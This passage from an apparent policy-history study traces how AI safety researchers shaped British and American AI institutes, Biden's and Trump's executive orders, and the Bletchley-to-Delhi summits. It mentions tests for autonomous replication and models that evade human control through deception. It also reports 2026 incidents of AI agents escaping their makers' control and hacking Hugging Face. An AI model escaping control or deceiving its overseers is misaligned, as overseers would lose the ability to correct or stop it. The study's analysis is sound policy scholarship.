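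This choice of partners gives some idea of what the taskforce's leaders believed. Hogarth justified the work mostly by the risk of misuse, such as people using AI to write malicious software or engineer pathogens, and by the need for a neutral tester so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". A security official with no interest in AI safety could have accepted both reasons. But the decision to test for autonomous replication makes sense only to people who think a model itself might escape control.

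### The objection to the "doomers"

In September 2023, Politico published Laurie Clarke's investigation "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Clarke argued that a network with ties to effective altruism had drawn the government towards speculative future dangers. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, cites her article in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, where it argues more broadly that concerns about existential risk have often eclipsed the harms that corporate control of AI already causes.

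The staff list supports the objection's point about access. People from a small field, some of whom had worked together, took posts and contracts within weeks. Christiano sat on the advisory board while ARC Evals, part of the research centre he had co-founded, was a partner. Hogarth's report stated that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. But such policies deal with financial interests, and Clarke's complaint was largely about a shared outlook, which officials do not have to declare.

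The record suggests that ministers also heard from others. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, later became AI Now's own chief AI scientist. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI catastrophe, reviewed the government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), as did Bengio and Christiano. The reviewers only commented on the paper and did not endorse it. For a companion paper, the government's science office, GO-Science, drew on more than 50 experts between April and September.

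It is harder to establish whether safety displaced work on present harms. The white paper had left discrimination and similar problems to existing regulators before the taskforce existed, so Hogarth had no large programme on them to take money from. Ethics researchers could still fairly say that ministers found £100 million for safety but not for present harms.

The worry about ties to companies has since grown. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research.

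### From safety to security

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park. Araujo and colleagues put the institute's budget at £100 million until 2030, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart's first year or so, and noted that the British institute had no regulatory powers. In spring 2024 the British institute appointed Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, as chief technology officer, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

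In February 2025, seven months after Labour came to power, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced a team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Political interest in AI safety was low at the time. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

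Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that such a body could survive this change of mood. In Whittlestone's view, institutes that monitor AI appeal to governments that care little about safety because the same work helps officials spot useful technology and defend against foreign threats.

The AI Security Institute has since published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. It has also measured how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed ones at cyber tasks. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

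*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and in September 2026 it lost some of that access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. The American government withdrew its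 request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access.

The institute's standing rose at home. On 23 September, Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, a new body separate from the earlier taskforce of a similar name (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In late November, the institute's directors sent a warning to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much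 more capable systems.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The letter contains the first two of the AI safety community's four causal beliefs almost unchanged. As Haas expected of institutionalisation, a belief that outsiders had argued for in 2023 reached a new prime minister from a different party as official advice.

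### Would Downing Street have acted anyway?

The best candidate for a policy option that was closed off is the original plan for the taskforce announced in April 2023, which was to help Britain build and adopt foundation models. Ministers had approved and funded the plan, so it was a credible alternative. The taskforce's purpose changed so completely that in September Computer Weekly described it as having been created to advance AI safety research. But the industrial ambition didn't disappear. Hogarth's team helped to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and in January 2025 Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan made AI central to its hopes for growth.

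Prestige explains some of what Sunak did. He wanted Britain to lead the world on AI, and a summit with a deadline gave him a reason to hire quickly. In October 2023 he was pressing other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). But prestige doesn't fully explain why he chose a safety institute, since a national language model might have brought prestige too, or why Labour kept the institute when it had little reason to protect his legacy.

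Industrial policy is a weaker explanation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the cluster of testing firms and think tanks around the institute with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. But those benefits came later, and the original plan would have served industry more directly.

National security is the most serious rival explanation. National security officials outnumbered AI researchers on the first advisory board, and the government drew on intelligence assessments for its paper on frontier risks, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Once models could find software flaws, GCHQ would have wanted to test them even if no one had written about "God-like AI". Without the safety researchers, Britain would probably still have set up a unit to test models for hacking and weapons risks, though perhaps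 later and inside an intelligence agency. Such a unit would have been much less likely to test for autonomous replication in 2023, and its directors would have been much less likely to write to the prime minister about AI systems that build their successors.

The companies' interests could also explain the institute's form. They offered access to their models just after the government had ruled out a law, and an institute that could test models but not block their release posed little threat to them. Their chief executives also had access to Sunak in May 2023, so safety researchers may have reached him partly through their own employers. The evidence does not show how much they influenced him directly and how much through those employers.

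The researchers seem to have had more influence over what the government looked for and who looked for it than over whether the government acted at all. This resembles Dunlop's case of experts who control only the means, except that the researchers also added a danger for the government to look for.

### The delayed bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not name a bill, and ministers then repeatedly delayed one. Shearer and Davies (2025) wrote in *Code Dependency* that the government's rhetoric on AI in its first months was "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential". They feared that its approach would reinforce the monopolies of the big technology companies.

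Pressure returned in 2026, when Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's escaped agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was positioning itself as a world leader on AI rules without agreeing on how far they should go. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government also began to look at AI risks, including loss of control, through a cyber security bill already before Parliament.

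A week later it tabled an amendment to a bill about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* noted that the details would come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. This is the closest British ministers have come to turning the institute's work into a legal duty.

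They were much less willing to pass a law on AI itself. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would first seek international agreement through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 6 December, six days after Burnham read out the institute's warning, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reported his argument that no single country could pass such a law on its own and that Britain might lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that the institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

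This helps to explain why the safety researchers' influence produced a lasting institute but no law. The institute cost little, did not threaten any company's business and was useful to the security services, so each of the three prime ministers after Sunak's first announcement could find a reason to keep it or leave it alone. A law would have imposed costs on American companies that Britain depends on.

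 The institute's success also gave ministers an argument against legislating, because its voluntary access to models had become something they could lose.

The argument has some force, but the evidence for it is thin. The September episode showed that a decision in Washington could cut off Britain's access even if Britain passed no law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union, which has an AI law. On that measure, having such a law makes a difference to at most a few releases in every hundred, although the figures do not measure how long the delays lasted or how important the models were.

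## The US executive branch: the 2023 order, the fellows and the institute

For less than fifteen months, the United States legally required developers to report on their most powerful AI models, a requirement Britain still lacks. President Joe Biden created it by executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The testing institute that Biden's government founded in the same period has survived under its third name, with $10 million a year and no permanent director.

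### Grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the AI safety community's presence in Washington. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brendan Bordelon traced the grants in Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

The largest grants he found went to think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, which has advised the American government for decades, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director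 and then overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House. In September 2023 he also became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

The foundation also paid for staff, setting aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it had effectively created. Horizon helps people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, find one- or two-year placements in government and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* By October 2023, each of the three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

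The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside bodies pay the salaries of people who work in government. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, attracted criticism for something similar before Horizon did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts how it indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff.

The critics in Bordelon's reporting objected to both the money and the ideas. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to the leading AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared the ethics researchers' worry about distraction from present harms. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than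 half a dozen sceptical researchers made a similar complaint about the number of funded staff on Capitol Hill and in the agencies.

The organisations rejected these charges. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. This seems to conflict with a document last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also told applicants there that they did not need any particular worldview.

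The fellows are weaker evidence of influence on the executive branch than you might expect from their numbers. Most of the fellows whose work Bordelon could describe were in Congress. According to their offices, one had little to do with AI policy and another had worked largely on a semiconductor law. Bordelon did not show that any fellow wrote part of the executive order, and the people with a documented role in it came from the think tanks.

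### RAND's part in the order

According to Rob Reich's *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), one of the order's chief architects was Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser who had previously worked at CSET. Reich is a political philosopher at Stanford who later worked at the American institute.

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to draft the order. A letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published in 2024, summarises his findings. By its account, RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, on safety and security. The letter adds that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress in 2023.

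RAND's spokesman played down its role in drafting the order, saying that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he also argued that RAND exists to produce and share research. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) also found concern inside RAND. The letter is a hostile source, since it accuses RAND of close ties to technology companies that stood to benefit, but RAND disputed only how much it had helped.

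This is better evidence than most studies of expert influence have, because it connects named people to a specific section of a document. But it doesn't show that RAND changed anyone's mind. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a leading information scientist at RAND, had both worked in Biden's White House. Officials may have asked their former colleagues to write down policies the officials already wanted. If so, RAND was closer to what Dunlop calls a governmental community, in which decision-makers pick the members.

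This leaves open where the officials got their views. Buchanan came from CSET, a centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and Matheny had left the White House for RAND months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People who took catastrophic risk seriously were therefore in government before the public alarm began, as Cross's account of epistemic communities would predict. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a generally critical article, warns that such ties do not prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

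### What developers had to report

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such threats: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

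The order told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to make developers of such models report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws and the possibility of self-replication

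Until the secretary defined the technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that state legislators later borrowed. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in about twelve days.

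The reporting rules did not let officials block a model. Several members and allies of the safety community had wanted the stronger step of licensing. On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, telling them he had also shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later said this was because it was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, also supported it.

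The companies were split over licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark objected that this "looks like picking winners". Biden could hardly have set up a licensing system without Congress, so the order may have been as much as its supporters could get from him.

The third example of a dual-use model, one that deceives the people overseeing it, shows the causal beliefs of AI safety researchers most clearly. Alignment researchers worried about this kind of deception long before security agencies took it up. An expert on biological weapons could have written the first example and a cybersecurity official the second, and even the interest in self-replication has a precedent in computer worms.

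Researchers who study AI's present harms also got much of what they wanted. The order's eight principles covered civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and it cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House had published in 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, was one of the sharpest critics of the safety network in Bordelon's coverage. Biden could credibly have based his 2023 policy on the Blueprint alone, but he combined it with the safety proposals. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* calls the result the longest executive order ever written. The reporting duties in Section 4, however, reflected the safety community's concerns much more than its critics'.

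### An institute without a budget

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit, days after Biden signed the order. Leading companies had already agreed with the White House to let the government test their newest models before release, and the institute's job was to design and run the tests. These tests mostly covered dangers to national security, along with autonomous replication.

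The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. Congress never authorised or funded it, and Reich recalls that it ran on "basically couch change" from the department's budget. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024. Reich joined in April as roughly the fifth staff member, on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government.

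Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, started the same day and took charge of developing the tests. In March 2024 VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his expected appointment, partly because they thought his links to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how widespread the opposition was. Reich remembers working productively with the technical staff, but he arrived after the reported dispute.

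OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal testing agreements in August 2024. Reich had no direct knowledge of the earlier talks over the voluntary commitments, but he doubts that they were difficult, because outside testing served the companies' interests. The companies could say that outsiders had tested their models, and they might be better protected if a model later caused a disaster. The institute's staff worried about this too, and kept repeating that the institute did not certify models as safe, since they tested for only a narrow range of risks.

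NIST also invited outside organisations to join a consortium, which had more than 200 members when it began in February 2024. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses the consortium as one of two cases to examine how researchers who study AI's social effects take part in policymaking. Advisers often tell such researchers to "translate" their findings into simpler language for officials. The paper concludes that clear communication is not enough, and that influence depends on building relationships under uneven conditions.

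Oduro and colleagues have a stake in the question, since three of the four work at Data & Society, which does this kind of research. But their conclusion fits the rest of the American record, and it favours policy network theory over Haas's. Consortium membership gave an organisation a formal role in the AI Safety Institute's work, and Kelly, Buchanan and Christiano had posts from which they could shape policy or the tests. Oduro and colleagues also recommend existing routes into government that many academics may not know about, whereas Horizon had built a programme around one of them, the 1970 personnel law.

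### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A few days later he gave officials 180 days to write a new plan for AI (PRIA, *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race*, 2025). The compulsory reports lost their legal basis, but testing continued. In March, Reich believed that most of the institute's staff were still there and that no company had abandoned its commitments. He thought the narrow focus on national security would help, because a Republican administration had as much reason to worry about biological weapons and automated cyberattacks.

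In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) assigned it to evaluate Chinese models. The plan also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) described the centre as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

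In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing, though some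 members of the administration had talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs.

| | Biden's order and institute | Trump's order and centre, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from developers | Compulsory above a compute threshold | Voluntary |
| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements with two companies | Voluntary agreements with five companies, and a voluntary framework for early access |
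| Dangers that define a covered model | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Who sets the criteria | Commerce secretary | NSA director |

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took temporary charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The administration finished its framework for early access in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

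In late September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump met the heads of the leading companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He also renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

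A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more money. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

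Haas expected a belief to last once it had staff and a budget. In Washington, model testing lasted because officials could justify it as defence against hackers and foreign rivals. The criteria in the June 2026 order did not include whether models might deceive their overseers, although some of the researchers who worried about this may still have been running the tests.

### Would the White House have acted anyway?

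The success of ChatGPT explains the timing of the 2023 order better than its contents. It made AI an urgent issue for governments, which gave people with prepared proposals a chance to get them adopted, much as Kingdon describes. This account fits the order as a whole, which included proposals on civil rights, labour, privacy and biosecurity, but it does not explain why developers had to report on self-replication.

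Biden was also interested in AI himself. He discussed it with California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in San Francisco in June 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, whom Buchanan advised, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself, heard cloned voices and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Those experiences could explain the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content. They probably also made Biden more willing to sign a long order, but they don't explain its requirement to report the locations of the country's largest computing clusters.

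The influence of national security concerns is harder to separate from that of the safety community, because some of the same people represented both. Matheny had run national security policy on technology before he led RAND. The two groups also wanted some of the same policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour limits on chip exports to China.

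Under a different president's order in 2026, with Buchanan gone and the NSA in charge of the criteria, the government still wanted early access to models but looked only for cyber abilities. Comparing this with the 2023 order gives weak evidence that security officials would have arrived at some form of testing without the safety researchers, and that the researchers added the concern about loss of control. The comparison is imperfect because models had become much better at hacking by 2026, and any government would have paid more attention to that.

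Company lobbying best explains the limits of both policies. An earlier draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed up to 30. The companies had readily accepted voluntary testing in 2023. Lobbying explains the compulsory reports less convincingly, because they gave the companies little beyond what the voluntary agreements already provided. It also does not explain why OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the testing centre more money, unless the company valued the government's approval, as Reich had suspected.

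Trump's change of tone in September 2026 was the shift least influenced by expert persuasion. It followed a series of incidents, and he responded by meeting company executives and appointing an intelligence chief. Safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, which may have helped officials understand them. But nobody in the public record of that month played the role that Buchanan and RAND played in 2023.

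## The international summits and the scientific report

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and the safety researchers' concerns became less prominent at them over time. The governments warned of catastrophic harm in the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, but the declaration from the fourth, in New Delhi, does not contain the word "risk". The concerns remained in a scientific report that ministers had agreed on at Bletchley, which became a regular publication over the same period. The report's chair went on to co-chair a new panel at the United Nations.

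### Bletchley: the agenda and the guests

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government briefing for the event, limited the summit's focus to misuse, such as a criminal using AI to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and national governments. A summit on those subjects was therefore a credible alternative, which the government rejected in writing.

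Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on their 2024 models as OpenAI had on GPT-4, and said that neither they nor governments could predict what those models would be able to do. He also counted bias as a safety risk, and said that the summit had included sessions on AI's effects on society. But his main aim had been modest, and he said that in the summer he would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

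The UK government limited its AI Safety Summit to about 100 participants. The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes much of the AI safety community: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research and their main funder, Open Philanthropy. It also includes 40 industry bodies, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

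Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* on behalf of Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated it. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted attention for people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan.

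The signatories were right about unions, since the guest list names none, but only partly right about critics. The list includes two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.

Deepak P. (2024) argued in *AI Safety* that governments and companies had created the enthusiasm for AI safety with little involvement from university AI researchers, who had spent years holding conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. This is a good argument against the claim that the AI profession shaped the Bletchley summit. It is weaker against the claim that a small group of specialists did, because Haas never required an epistemic community to represent its profession.

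All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration, as did the European Union. Most of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, covers issues that could come up at any technology conference, such as human rights, fairness, privacy and the digital divide. But in the fourth paragraph, the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

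The declaration contains the first of the safety community's four causal beliefs, that AI is advancing quickly, and a cautious version of the second, that AI's makers do not fully understand it. It doesn't mention the third, that competition makes everyone less careful, which would have been awkward in a text that the competitors had to sign. On the fourth, the signatories accepted that harm could be catastrophic but did not say that it could be irreversible.

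### Seoul and the network of institutes

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), issued by leaders of ten countries and the European Union, made safety, innovation and inclusivity equal goals. The next day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further on severe risks than Bletchley had, even though the declaration had seemed to dilute the focus on safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model might help people outside government to make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or through "autonomous replication and adaptation".

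That last phrase was ARC Evals' name for one of the abilities it tested for. Ministers who had probably never heard of the test a year earlier used the phrase in a diplomatic text. This is the clearest case in the series of a causal belief passing from researchers to governments, because a diplomat with no contact with the field is unlikely to have come up with the wording.

The ministers took little action on the belief compared with what they said about it. They hoped to prepare proposals before the next summit for thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, but they never agreed on shared thresholds. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and those promises lasted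 longer than the ministers' own.

The leaders also agreed to build a network of government-backed institutes that would share research and testing methods. Japan had founded an institute in February 2024, and by that October Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies. They thought this might be the first institutional model for governing AI that several governments had adopted in similar form. Haas expected ideas to spread between governments in this way, though each government altered the model. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, France put more weight on innovation, and the European Union's AI Office, unlike the British, American and Japanese institutes, could regulate.

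The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done when renaming their own institutes.

### Paris and Delhi

France named the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), its five workstreams covered public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. Safety had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, but here it was part of one workstream.

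Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) urged governments to keep advanced AI as the core of the series and put other subjects on a second track. It argued that a clear scope had helped the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, and warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in safety. Its 30 authors, who did not all endorse every recommendation, included well-connected members of the community, among them Yoshua Bengio, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Google DeepMind, and Henry de Zoete, who later co-wrote the British institute's warning to Burnham.

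They did not get what they asked for. The French agenda was largely fixed by the time they published, so the Paris summit is a poor test of their influence. India had a year to consider the advice but built its summit around seven pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing.

American policy had changed as well. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts speeches by two vice presidents. In London during the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. In Paris, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of safety.

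Business Standard reported that fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Their reasons seem to have differed. Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected, in effect, that the statement had too little about danger, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security.

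Both countries signed the declaration in Delhi a year later, as did China. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It asks for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

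| Declaration | Worst harm it names | Loss of control | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Deception, evasion of oversight, autonomous replication | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
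| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Not mentioned | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US or Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | None | Not mentioned | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China |

Catastrophic risk entered the declarations in 2023, was described most specifically in 2024 and was gone by 2025. Over those years the summits changed hosts and the United States changed presidents. Each host sets its own agenda, and France and India wanted investment and a share of the technology. No scientific finding explains the disappearance, since models became more capable over the same period and the evidence that they could deceive their testers grew. This fits Löblová's account of experts who fail because policymakers no longer want what they offer. It also suggests that the safety community owed much of its success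 at Bletchley to a British prime minister who wanted the same summit.

Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

### How the scientific report is made

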